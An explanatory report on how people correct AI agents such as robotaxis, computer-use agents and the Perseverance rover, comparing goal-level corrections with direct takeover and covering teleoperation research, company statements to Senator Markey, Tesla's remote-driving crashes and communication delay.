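# Correcting AI agents by setting goals and waypoints or by taking direct control

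## What a correction can specify, from a single action to a goal

An AI agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out to complete a task. Driverless cars are agents, and so are computer-use agents, which operate software through a screen, browser, mouse and keyboard as a person would. When an agent makes a mistake or gets stuck, a person who is watching can correct it in two broad ways. In a goal-level correction, the person changes what the agent is trying to do next, for instance by rewriting a step of its plan, and leaves the actions to the agent. In a takeover, the person performs the actions in the agent's place.

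A person correcting a machine can specify anything from a single action to a goal. Engineers have worked on this choice since the 1960s, when they wanted to handle objects on the moon and the sea floor from a safe distance. It arose again with driverless cars, which sometimes need help from staff in a remote control centre, and now arises with computer-use agents that fill in forms and spend money.

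### The agent loop and its two levels

At each moment an agent has information about its situation, which researchers call the state, s. For a car, s includes the car's own position and the objects its software has detected in camera and laser data. For a computer-use agent, s is roughly what is on the screen, plus the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that the agent uses to choose an action a based on s.

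It helps to split the policy in two. A high-level policy picks a subgoal g, an intermediate result on the way to finishing the task:

g ~ π_H(g | s)

A low-level policy then picks actions that serve the subgoal:

a ~ π_L(a | s, g)

The first line means that the agent draws g from a probability distribution over subgoals, given the state. The second means that it draws an action from a distribution over actions, given the state and the subgoal. The two policies run at different speeds. A car might keep the subgoal "pull in at the kerb" for ten seconds while adjusting its steering many times a second. A subgoal is a waypoint when it is a place or state to pass through, such as a point on the road or a page in a web form.

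In a goal-level correction, the person replaces the subgoal g with a different one, g′, and the agent continues to draw its actions from π_L(a | s, g′). In a takeover, the person replaces the action a by controlling the steering or the mouse pointer directly, and π_L has no effect until the takeover ends. A takeover does not change the high-level policy π_H, so when the person lets go, the agent returns to whatever subgoal π_H selects. That is harmless if the person has moved the agent into a state where its usual choices are good, but the takeover does not help if the choice of subgoal was the mistake.

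Some real systems have more than two levels, so "select 6 July in the calendar" can be a subgoal for the software that moves the pointer but a single action for the planner that arranges the trip. In others, one model does everything, and g is only a line of text in a written plan.

Vehicle researchers draw much the same boundary. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) divide a car's software into stages that sense, plan and act, and classify human help by the stage that uses it. If the car uses the input only to sense or to plan, the help is remote assistance, and the car is still driving. If the input goes to the controllers or actuators, it is remote driving. The equipment the person uses does not determine the category. In one example, a car has stopped because it mistook a shadow or a road marking for an obstacle, and the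 remote person uses a steering wheel and pedals as if to drive over it. Shi and colleagues count this as assistance as long as the car's software takes from those movements only the information that the object is harmless.

In their scheme, a person can also change a third variable, s, through input at the sensing stage. Input at the planning stage changes g, and input at the acting stage changes a.

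### A blocked car and a wrong date

Suppose a driverless car on a narrow two-way street comes up behind a double-parked delivery truck. The car's software treats the truck as a vehicle waiting in traffic, so the car stops behind it and waits. A remote operator watching the video can correct the car at goal level by clicking a few points that lead into the opposite lane, past the truck and back again. The car still works out the steering and speed, and it brakes if a cyclist comes around the front of the truck. The operator can instead take over, steering and braking from her desk until the car is clear and she hands control back. She then has to spot the cyclist herself on slightly delayed video. Either correction works because the problem was limited to that one truck.

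Suppose a computer-use agent has to book a trip from Berlin to Lisbon, out on 6 July and back on 10 July. It types 06/07 into the departure field. The site puts the month first, so it shows flights for 7 June, and the agent starts comparing their fares. The user takes the mouse, picks 6 July from the site's calendar, which corrects the list of flights, and hands back control. The agent then types 10/07 for the return date and gets flights for 7 October.

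The goal-level correction "Set the departure date to 6 July" does no better. That was already the agent's subgoal, so the agent may well type 06/07 again. Editing the plan so that the agent picks both dates from the calendar and checks them on the results page would work, as would telling the agent that this site puts the month first. The mistake was in s, the agent's information about the site, and only a correction that deals with the date format can fix both fields.

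### The range of corrections

| Correction | Who plans | Who executes | Who reacts to surprises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New goal | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Edited plan | Person sets the steps, agent fills them in | Agent | Agent |
| Waypoint or path | Person sets the route, agent plans the motion along it | Agent | Agent |
| Choice among offered options | Agent proposes, person picks | Agent | Agent |
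| Corrected fact about the scene | Agent | Agent | Agent, but the person must watch if the fact overrules a hazard |
| Blended control | Person | Person, within limits that software enforces | Both |
| Full takeover | Person | Person | Person |
| Stop | Nobody | Agent carries out the halt | Agent during the halt, then the person |

A new goal specifies the least about how to proceed. The operator tells the car to let its passenger out here, or the traveller tells the agent to find a train instead, and the agent decides everything else. A plan edit is more specific because it changes the written steps that an agent intends to follow. For example, the operator might have the car turn back and use the next street. After an edit, the unchanged steps may no longer fit. If the traveller swaps the flight for a train but leaves in a later step about choosing an aisle seat near the front of the plane,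 the agent has to notice that the step no longer applies.

Setting waypoints can be close to taking over. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes systems in which the operator clicks points on a camera image or a map and software joins them into a path. The car follows that path but takes account of what it perceives, so it can depart from the points to some extent. In another design, the operator also sets a speed at each point, and the car follows the result strictly, without replanning. The survey reasonably classes this strict version as remote driving, even though the clicks may look identical, since the car no longer adapts the route when something gets in the way. For the travel agent, a waypoint would be a state of the screen, such as a results page with 6 July at the top.

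Choosing among options takes the person only a click, but they can choose only from the options shown. In the car systems that Majstorović and colleagues survey, the software generates many possible paths, groups the similar ones and shows the operator the best of each group. The search favours smooth paths that do not cross lane markings, which is sensible on most roads but could keep the one useful path off the screen when the car is behind a double-parked truck.

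A person who corrects a fact specifies neither a subgoal nor an action. If the operator reports that the truck is parked, s changes, and π_H may then select "overtake" without further help. For practical purposes, this belongs with the goal-level corrections, since the agent still plans and acts. In the vehicle version, the operator outlines a doubtful object and marks the area as an obstacle or as free space. Shi and colleagues point out that a car told by a person that an area is drivable may ignore an object it had detected there, and its collision avoidance can fail at that spot. They therefore require the person to keep watching, which is much of the work that assistance was supposed to save.

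With blended control, the person and the software act at the same time. A simple form is a weighted average, a = λ·a_person + (1 − λ)·a_agent, where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the person's share. Majstorović and colleagues describe a similar system that gives the software more authority as the operator's steering becomes riskier. Other designs let the operator's commands through unless a collision is imminent. Averaging makes sense for steering angles but very little sense for mouse clicks, because there is no useful point halfway between "Pay" and "Cancel". On a computer, blended control would more plausibly be a filter on the user's clicks that, for example, holds back a purchase above the budget.

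In a full takeover, the person has to deal with everything, including a cyclist, a pop-up window or a session that expires during payment. Software can still help, for example by drawing a suggested path over the video, which the remote driver follows by hand and leaves when necessary. When the person hands back control, the agent has to observe the current state before it acts on anything it recorded earlier, because the person may have changed several pages while it was idle.

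A stop is the easiest correction to give and the least informative, since it rules out what the agent was doing without specifying an alternative. Stopping can also be unsafe. A car that stops in the opposite lane while passing a truck is in more danger than one that finishes passing, and an agent that stops after paying for an outbound flight but before booking the return leaves its user without a flight home.

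### Supervisory control

The idea that a person might send a machine goals as well as movements comes from research on remote manipulation, the handling of distant objects with mechanical arms. Early arms stood just beyond a shielding wall in nuclear laboratories and copied the operator's hand movements. A manipulator on the moon could not work that way, because commands and pictures would arrive late. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of manipulation*, set out design concepts for an alternative. In a magazine article of the same year, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) described it as a computer-controlled remote unit that could make limited decisions under an operator's supervision.

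McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested this idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a computer with a cathode ray screen. Operators turned two knobs to move a pair of fingers, grip a block and put it into a narrow hole. They could also call up three automatic routines: one gripped and lifted the block, one lowered it in search of the hole, and one set it down and released it. While a routine ran, the program ignored the operator's direct commands, but the operator could switch the routine off at any time. In the notation above, the operator had stopped supplying a and begun to supply g. McCandlish found that the routines helped somewhat when the task was hard to do directly, but they required more training and eased the perceptual burden more than they saved time. Operators also tended to want a view of the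 scene while a routine ran, to be confident that it was doing what they had intended.

Sheridan recalls in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that supervision also helped when the link had no delay, if avoiding a collision or keeping hold of an object required a faster reaction than a distant person could manage. Sheridan also lists what a supervisor communicates: goals, constraints, plans, contingencies, assumptions, suggestions and orders. This list already covers most of the table above, with assumptions bearing on s, plans on g and orders on a.

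*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the control of underwater vehicles and their arms at different degrees of automation, and became known for its ten-level scale. At level 1, the person does the whole job up to the point of giving it to the computer to carry out. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6, it tells the person in time for them to stop the action. At level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. The scale is still good for describing who decides, but it is less useful for describing corrections because it leaves out how much each decision covers. For example, a traveller who approves one mouse click and one who approves a whole itinerary are both at level 5.

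Goal-level correction requires less of the person and more of the agent than takeover does. The operator who clicks a path round the truck makes one decision and sends a short message, and she does not need fast reactions or a steady hand. But the car's perception, motion planning and steering control all have to work, and the fault that stopped the car may lie in one of them. With takeover, a remote driver can rescue a car whose planner has failed outright, provided that the video link holds and the driver sees the cyclist in time.

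## How remote staff advise driverless vehicles, and when they drive them

A remote operator can help a stopped car only through the parts of its software that still work. The software senses, plans and then acts. To plan, it chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting or overtaking, then a path, then a speed for each point on the path. Majstorović and colleagues sort the ways of helping from a distance into six teleoperation concepts, according to which parts of this sequence a person replaces or adjusts.

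### Six teleoperation concepts

In direct control, a remote operator takes over from almost all of the car's driving software. The car sends video and other sensor data over a mobile network, and the operator sends back steering angles, pedal positions and gear changes. Only the sensors, the link and the actuators have to work, so direct control can rescue a car from nearly any software failure. However, a slow or unstable link affects direct control more than any other method, and the operator has a poorer sense of the surroundings than someone in the driver's seat. Engineers have tried to compensate, for instance with displays that predict the positions of the car and the traffic around it.

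In shared control, a form of blended control, the operator uses the wheel and pedals while software on the car overrides any command that would cause a collision or take the car off the road. The designs in the survey use model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly simulates the next few seconds of motion and picks the commands that score best within its safety limits. This protection depends on accurate perception. If the car has stopped for an obstacle that does not exist, the same false detection can also prevent the operator from driving on.

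In trajectory guidance, the car follows the operator's path and speeds without replanning. In one design, the operator adds segments of several metres at a time, and the car stops at the end of the last one if no new segment has arrived. Another design converts every movement of the operator's wheel and pedals into a short trajectory that ends in a standstill, so the car always has a planned stop. In both designs, the operator no longer has to keep the car stable over a delayed link.

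Direct control, shared control and trajectory guidance all count as remote driving. The other three concepts are forms of remote assistance.

In waypoint guidance, a remote operator takes over choosing the manoeuvre and the rough path, while the car still plans its own motion along the points. Operators usually set the points by clicking, but in one system the operator drives a simulated car through a virtual scene and the real car follows the recorded points. The operator can do little once the points are sent, so the car tends to move in stops and starts.

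In collaborative planning, which Majstorović and colleagues call interactive path planning, the software offers several paths and the operator picks one. The software then refines that path to keep it smooth and clear of obstacles. Perception, trajectory planning and control must all work, because the operator only chooses the path. Later researchers have extended the term to cover operators changing the limits of the planner's search, for example by letting it use the opposite lane.

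In perception modification, a remote operator corrects a fact about the scene and leaves planning and control to the vehicle. The first version dealt only with detected objects that weren't there or were harmless. An operator could in principle also correct the map, the drivable area or the predicted movement of another vehicle, but would need to see the sensor data and the car's model of the scene side by side to find the error.

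### What eight experts preferred

How useful each concept is depends on what usually goes wrong. In *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024) started by analysing 2,629 occasions when automated driving systems in California disengaged, or stopped driving, between December 2020 and November 2021. Object detection accounted for 708 of these, path planning for 669, and actuator faults, which no remote person can fix, for 137. About four in five had causes that Brecht and colleagues judged solvable remotely.

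They then looked for studies that had compared the concepts with one another and found six. All six compared direct control with another concept, which was shared control in four studies, trajectory guidance in one and perception modification in one. Shared control reduced collisions in two of the studies. Trajectory guidance, tested only in simulation, coped better with delay and slippery roads but took longer. Perception modification put less mental load on operators. Nobody had compared two forms of assistance with each other, or compared waypoint guidance or collaborative planning with any other concept.

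To fill the gap, Brecht and colleagues invited eight specialists from universities and companies to a workshop in Munich. The specialists watched simulated recordings of five situations in which a car gets stuck. For each situation they rated all six concepts on completion time, the risk created by an operator's mistake, robustness to an unstable network, mental demand, and controllability, which meant how well an operator can judge the situation and act on it. They also ranked the concepts for each situation, with 1 as the best and ties sharing a rank:

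| Situation | Direct control | Shared control | Trajectory guidance | Waypoint guidance | Collaborative planning | Perception modification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False obstacle in bad weather | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unmapped roadworks | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Badly parked car at a junction | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Double-parked car, solid centre line | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
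| Left turn across busy traffic | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Perception modification ranked first, alone or tied, in three situations and last in the other two. Half the experts thought it could not solve the left turn, because the car already sees the oncoming traffic but fails to use a gap, so it was unclear what an operator would correct. Shared control did well in the left turn but badly with the false obstacle, where its collision avoidance interferes.

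Remote assistance beat remote driving on every criterion except controllability. Even so, the experts ranked shared control first overall because it applied to so many kinds of failure. Brecht and colleagues recommend building perception modification and collaborative planning for problems that are static and easy to see, and shared control for the rest. Those are situations that change from moment to moment, require negotiating with other road users, or take a series of decisions, perhaps over a long stretch with a poor view.

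The ranking is expert opinion based on schematic descriptions, and nobody at the workshop operated any of the six concepts. Two assumptions probably affected the ranking. The experts assumed that direct control and trajectory guidance had no collision avoidance, though an engineer could add some. They also assumed that an operator using perception modification or collaborative planning could disconnect as soon as she had sent her input. She can't if she has to keep watching, as Shi and colleagues require when her input overrules a detected hazard. The division of labour between assistance and driving seems more reliable than the exact order of the concepts, because it follows from what each concept can change.

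### One assistance session, step by step

*Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (Le Large, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) implements a form of collaborative planning in simulation and times a session. A car on a one-lane road detects a smoking manhole cover, classifies it as an obstacle and stops in front of it 6 seconds into the run. The software treats a standstill as a problem after 25 seconds, so it requests an operator at 31 seconds.

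Her screen shows the video, the car's model of its surroundings and the limits on its planner. One limit concerns progress along the path:

θ_k ≤ θ_stop

Here θ_k is how far along the path the car will be at step k of its plan, and θ_stop is the farthest point it may reach. Because of the supposed obstacle, θ_stop lies just short of the manhole cover. The operator decides that the smoke is harmless, moves θ_stop beyond it and sends the new value at 57 seconds. The car stays where it is while the planner computes a trajectory up to the new limit and sends it back as a proposal. If the operator disliked the proposal, she would have to adjust the limits again.

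She approves the proposal at 61 seconds, and the car drives over the manhole cover. Because the car is now outside the conditions its designers approved, she watches throughout and can still stop it. Her console keeps resending the approval signal in case of connection errors. At 78 seconds she hands control back. Of the 47 seconds since the request, she spent 26 understanding the scene and entering the change, 4 on the proposal and 17 on supervision. An operator who could leave after approving would have finished in 30 seconds.

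In a second scenario, a concrete barrier has fallen off a truck and the car cannot pass it without breaking a traffic rule. This time the operator changes the side boundaries of the drivable area, and the same sequence follows. These are demonstrations, so the times illustrate how a session's time is divided but are poor evidence of how fast operators would be in regular service.

The simulated car could wait safely in its lane, but a truck on a freeway could not. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora requires its driverless trucks to remain safe if nobody answers their requests, for example by pulling off the freeway. The letter was one of seven that American companies sent to Senator Edward J. Markey in February and March 2026, after he asked about their remote staff.

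Motional, a robotaxi company, described a session in its letter. The car meets unusual traffic controls where it is about to pick up or drop off a passenger. It stops and sends the remote centre a description of the situation and a proposed plan. A remote staff member, whom Motional calls an agent, approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes in a row to get round congestion. The car checks its surroundings again when it carries out the plan and does not proceed if something is in the way.

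At Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, the car often keeps driving without waiting for an answer to its question. It may send a question even when it could proceed with confidence. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before a person answers. Waymo also pointed Markey to a video in which a car receives a suggested route but delays taking it because a cyclist is about to enter the path. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space, and the remote assistant proposes that it rejoin the road.

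### Six companies that advise and one that also drives

Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox all told Markey that their remote staff advise the vehicles but do not drive them. Waymo titled its public statement on this distinction *Advice, not control* (2026).

Remote staff give help that ranges from simple checks to driving choices. A Waymo assistant may only need to check whether a car is clean or has someone in it. Staff at Waymo, Zoox and Motional can suggest a path, as in waypoint guidance. May Mobility's staff suggest driving choices or approve ones that the vehicle proposes, including some outside its pre-approved behaviour, which is close to collaborative planning. Aurora compares its specialists to the dispatchers who talk to human truck drivers about an unusual road closure. Zoox's staff monitor the fleet and give guidance when a vehicle requests it, whereas Waymo's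 do not monitor vehicles between requests. At all six companies, the vehicle can reject the advice.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and each company benefits if people see its vehicles as fully autonomous. Waymo offers somewhat better evidence than the others. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme, visited one of its remote centres for several days and checked whether the work met an industry definition of assistance rather than driving.

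Waymo does have a tool that looks more like driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained employee could prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at a fixed steering angle, until it is out of the lane. By Shi and colleagues' criterion, this would be remote driving if the command went straight to the car's controllers, but Waymo does not say whether it does. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

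Tesla allows its remote staff to do more, according to its letter to Markey. When a robotaxi requests help, they can give advice, change the destination or a waypoint, restart the system, or nudge the car a short distance forwards or backwards. If these measures fail, they may drive it. The car must be at a standstill when they take over, though Tesla also gives the threshold as 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. The system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition before it accepts commands. Tesla says this arrangement lets an employee promptly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla technician.

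### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

American companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Tesla withheld its written accounts of these crashes from the public until May 2026. Three of the accounts released since then describe remote drivers hitting fixed objects at low speed.

In July 2025 a robotaxi in Austin stopped at the side of a street and would not go forward, so its safety monitor asked for help. A remote driver took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* adds that the monitor had minor injuries but did not go to hospital.

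The second crash, also in Austin, happened in January 2026 after a safety monitor asked for help with navigation. According to Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), the remote driver took over once the car had stopped, drove straight on and hit a temporary construction barricade at about 9 mph. The impact scraped the front left wing and a tyre.

The Houston crash happened in May 2026 and became public in July. An empty robotaxi had stopped on a dead-end residential road and was receiving remote help to get out when it went onto a grassy slope. As the operator continued the recovery, the car struck "a hidden tree stump" at 2 mph, according to NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026). Electrek reported that this was the first of Tesla's 22 crash reports to list the driver as remote. Tesla had entered "None" for the type of driver in the January report.

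The number of crashes with a remote driver in control has since grown to five, according to the newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), which covers federal data up to September. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the person took over. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 contained no such crash, as one would expect, because their staff do not drive the cars.

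The three accounts suggest a weakness in Tesla's arrangement. A fence, a barricade and a stump do not move, so to avoid them the remote drivers needed a clear view of what was close to the car and a good sense of distance more than fast reactions. Tesla's list of safeguards includes limits on speed and acceleration but not automatic collision avoidance. If there is none, Tesla's staff are using direct control, and shared control might have stopped the car before it hit the fence and the barricade. It would probably have helped less with the stump, which was hidden in grass. Tesla also did not say in these accounts whether its staff had tried a new waypoint before driving the car themselves, as its own order of measures requires.

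### Why nobody can compute a crash rate

Tesla has not published how many times its remote staff have driven its vehicles. Five crashes would be alarming in 50 drives but much less so in 50,000. All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff intervene, according to his office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Total mileage cannot substitute for the number of miles that people drove remotely, probably a few metres at a time. Tesla's robotaxis covered nearly 2 million miles without a safety monitor between January and September 2026, and Motorhead places three of the five crashes in that period. That is roughly one crash per 650,000 miles, but the software drove nearly all of those miles.

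Remote interventions that go well produce no crash reports, which is why, as Electrek observes, every intervention in those reports ended in a collision. Even a crash rate across all interventions would need careful interpretation, because remote drivers take over cars that are already stuck in awkward places. A fair comparison would be with what happens when someone advises a car in a similar place, or when a technician comes out to move it. Errors of advice are also harder to find in crash data. For example, a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information, but there was no collision.

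Waymo withholds the figures as trade secrets and argues that a raw count of requests would mislead because its cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility says that companies count differently, so their numbers would not be comparable. These are decent arguments against publishing a single number, but Markey had also asked for the number of sessions per mile or per trip and the proportion in which a person's input changed the driving plan. For takeovers, a company could answer both objections by also publishing the number and length of its remote drives.

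Partial figures can also mislead. Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The drop suggests that its cars have learned to get round such obstacles, but we can't tell from these percentages whether the total number of interactions rose or fell. Le Large and colleagues cite a figure of one intervention about every 2.5 miles by staff at Cruise, a former robotaxi company. That figure covers one company's older system and does not separate trivial questions from changes of path.

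### The case for keeping takeover

If a company decides that its remote staff will never drive, someone at the scene has to drive the car when it cannot drive itself. In March 2026, for example, a police officer had to drive a Waymo away after a shooting in Austin. Under Motional's procedure, if remote advice does not solve the problem, the car stays where it has stopped and the company may send someone out to it.

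Taking over in person let the officer see the street directly, without video delay. But a technician takes time to arrive, an officer at a shooting has other things to do, and a robotaxi like Zoox's has no steering wheel. An emergency scene also has most of the features that led the experts in Munich to prefer remote driving. It changes by the minute, and the driver has to respond to people waving and shouting instructions. A remote driver limited to 10 mph could at least have moved the car out of the way, provided the link held and she could see the people around the car.

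Security is the best argument against remote driving. Aurora designed its trucks not to accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, so an intruder who breaks into its network cannot drive them. A company that adds remote driving for rare emergencies has to protect that channel at all times. Tesla's speed cap and Waymo's fixed steering angles are compromises that limit the damage a mistaken or malicious remote driver could do while still allowing a stuck car to move.

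Laws on remote staff vary. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States, although Zoox mentions training requirements in California's rules. Shi and colleagues explain that German law has covered remote assistance since 2021. If a driverless vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must bring itself to a safe stop and alert a "technical supervisor". The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or suggest a different one, but the vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger someone. In December 2025 Germany also began to allow remote driving on public roads, under a separate five-year ordinance.

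## Communication delay and the number of agents one person can help

A remote driver sees where the car was a moment ago, and the car responds a moment after she turns the wheel. This delay, called latency, can be stated one-way, for example from the car's camera to her screen, or round-trip, which adds the time her command takes to reach the car. The round trip matters more for driving because she can't make the car respond to something on the road any faster than that, and her reaction time adds to the delay.

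At 10 mph, the cap on Tesla's remote drivers, a car covers about 4.5 metres a second. It travels 1.3 metres before a command based on the latest picture can take effect if the round trip takes 0.3 seconds, and 2.2 metres if it takes 0.5 seconds. At 30 mph the distances are 4.0 and 6.7 metres. The driver also sees the effect of her steering late. If the car does not seem to be turning yet, she may turn the wheel further, find she has turned too far, and overcorrect. She can avoid this by driving very slowly, or by making one small movement and waiting to see its effect.

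### Move and wait

Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a delay between an operator's controls and a remote manipulator. Most operators began to move and wait without being told to. They made a movement "open loop", meaning without seeing its effect, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next one. Ferrell could predict how long a task would take with delay from measurements made without it. Roughly:

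T ≈ T₀ + n·d

Here T₀ is the time the task takes with no delay, n is the number of times the operator has to stop and wait, and d is the round-trip delay.

Ferrell's manipulator could only grip and move in two directions. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) repeated the test with an arm that could move and turn as freely as a human hand. To delay the picture, Black threaded one video tape through two recorders, so that the second played back what the first had recorded 3.5 seconds earlier. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate over a peg. All three moved and waited, although nobody had told them about the technique. Each wait took slightly longer than the 3.5-second delay.

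The operators crossed open space in a few large movements but needed many small ones to line things up, so the delay caused the most trouble where the task required precision. They also had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds at a time while they waited, and even breathing could make the arm drift out of position.

An operator who makes twenty small movements under Black's delay spends at least 70 seconds waiting. If she can send the whole path at once, and the machine can follow it, she waits 3.5 seconds. With a round trip of 0.3 seconds, more typical of a car on a mobile network, she waits only 6 seconds for the same twenty movements. That wait is acceptable if the car can safely stop after each movement.

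A path also takes time to draw. *Trajectory Guidance* (Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2024) compared the two methods on a real driverless taxi with passengers aboard. An experienced operator guided it past a construction site on a German test track, seven times with a steering wheel and pedals, then seven times by clicking six or seven points for the car to follow. Direct control took 56.7 seconds on average and the drawn path took 72.6, including 21.4 seconds of planning. Once moving, the car finished about 10% faster than under direct control, even though the drawn paths were longer and kept further from the obstacles.

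The test used one operator, a fixed order and a private mobile network, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. Still, its results allow a rough estimate of how much delay would make drawing a path faster than driving remotely. If the driver had to stop and wait twenty times, while the drawn path needed two exchanges, one to have the car check it and one to approve it, the path would be quicker overall only if each round trip took at least about 0.9 seconds longer than it did on the test track.

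### Delay on the road

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected the following figures from the seven companies' letters and later correspondence:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
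| Motional | 300 ms from car to person, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not published | Not published |
| Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Motional's round trip is therefore about 380 milliseconds. Waymo's would be about 300 milliseconds for its American staff and 500 for its staff in the Philippines, if the delay is the same in both directions. All three are well short of 0.9 seconds, so on an ordinary day the time lost to waiting is a weak reason to prefer advice over slow remote driving. A better reason is the distance a car travels before its remote driver can react.

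Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that research, 28 people drove in a simulator, and their driving had already deteriorated at about 300 milliseconds, but this does not establish a safe limit. The office doesn't specify whether the 300 milliseconds is one-way or round-trip, although it sets the number beside one-way figures. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose staff drive remotely, gave no latency figures.

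No comparable limit exists for advice. Markey's office objects to Waymo's use of overseas staff partly because their delay is two-thirds longer. Waymo replied in its letter to Markey that the network route matters more than distance, since its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. Both points are fair, but an extra tenth of a second each way hardly matters when, according to Waymo, a car gets its answer in "a matter of seconds" on average. A person presumably spends most of that time looking at the scene and choosing a reply.

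Those seconds can still make advice out of date. If an operator takes ten seconds to draw a path around a parked truck, a cyclist may have ridden up beside the truck by the time the path arrives. So the car has to check the path against its current sensor data. In the test-track system, the car checked each path for safety and sent back the result, and the operator looked at the traffic again before approving the path. Either the car or the operator could trigger an emergency stop while the car was moving. Zoox similarly assured Markey in its letter that a robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the person giving it had been looking at an old image.

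Such a check works best for objects that have moved into the path. It is less reliable when the car asked for help because it could not interpret what it saw. One Waymo acted on wrong information from a remote assistant and passed a stopped school bus. Markey's office later asked whether a slow connection had shown the assistant an outdated view, but nobody has publicly answered.

### Driving on Mars

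On Mars, the delay rules out direct control. A signal from Earth took about twenty minutes to reach the Perseverance rover in December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. A driver who waited to see the result of each movement before sending the next would have needed about forty minutes per movement, and over thirteen hours for twenty movements.

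For 28 years, human drivers have planned routes for NASA's rovers as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover for NASA. Between waypoints, Perseverance uses its own navigation software to steer around obstacles. The software relies only on what is visible from the rover and cannot plan very far ahead, so a poor route chosen on Earth can get the rover stuck, as happened in 2009 when an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

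On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed waypoints that Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, had chosen. JPL's engineers gave Claude what they had learned from years of driving the rover, along with orbital images and terrain slope data. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables.

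The human drivers also corrected the plan. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had. Anthropic describes this and the other changes as minor. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

The drivers' change was a goal-level correction, made before the plan left Earth. With a delay this long, a person has to find most mistakes before the agent starts, and the agent has to handle whatever comes up along the way. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time they spend planning routes, which would let them fit in more drives, but the estimate is based on very little experience so far.

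### When nobody is watching the screen

The network delay between a computer-use agent and its user is usually short. A delay of 0.3 seconds makes a mouse pointer feel sluggish, but a booking form generally doesn't change until someone clicks. The important delay is the time before the user checks on the agent, since she may have started it and gone to a meeting.

The calculation for a moving car also applies to agents, with steps in place of metres. Suppose an agent takes one step every five seconds and its user checks on it after ten minutes. If it went wrong at the start, it has taken 120 wrong steps. By then, the travel agent that typed 06/07 and got flights for 7 June could have compared the fares, chosen a seat and paid. A faster connection would prevent almost none of those steps, and a faster agent would take more of them in the same ten minutes.

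The agent can instead stop and ask when it is unsure, as a robotaxi might. While it waits for the person's answer, it makes no further mistakes but also does no work. Her answer can also become outdated. If she approves a €180 fare but the airline has since raised it to €240, the agent should notice the new price before it pays, just as a car should notice the cyclist. Asking only helps with mistakes the agent suspects, so it would not have helped the agent that misread the date format, which had no doubts about its reading.

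Once the person is looking, delay causes much less trouble in a takeover on a computer than in a takeover of a car. She can click, wait for the page to load and click again, as people normally do on websites. But the takeover takes time she could have spent on other agents.

### Fan-out

Human-robot interaction researchers can estimate how many agents one person can serve. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. They called the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out.

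Suppose that an agent needs a person for an interaction time IT and can then work alone for a neglect time NT. One full cycle lasts IT + NT, so the agent takes up this share of her time:

IT / (IT + NT)

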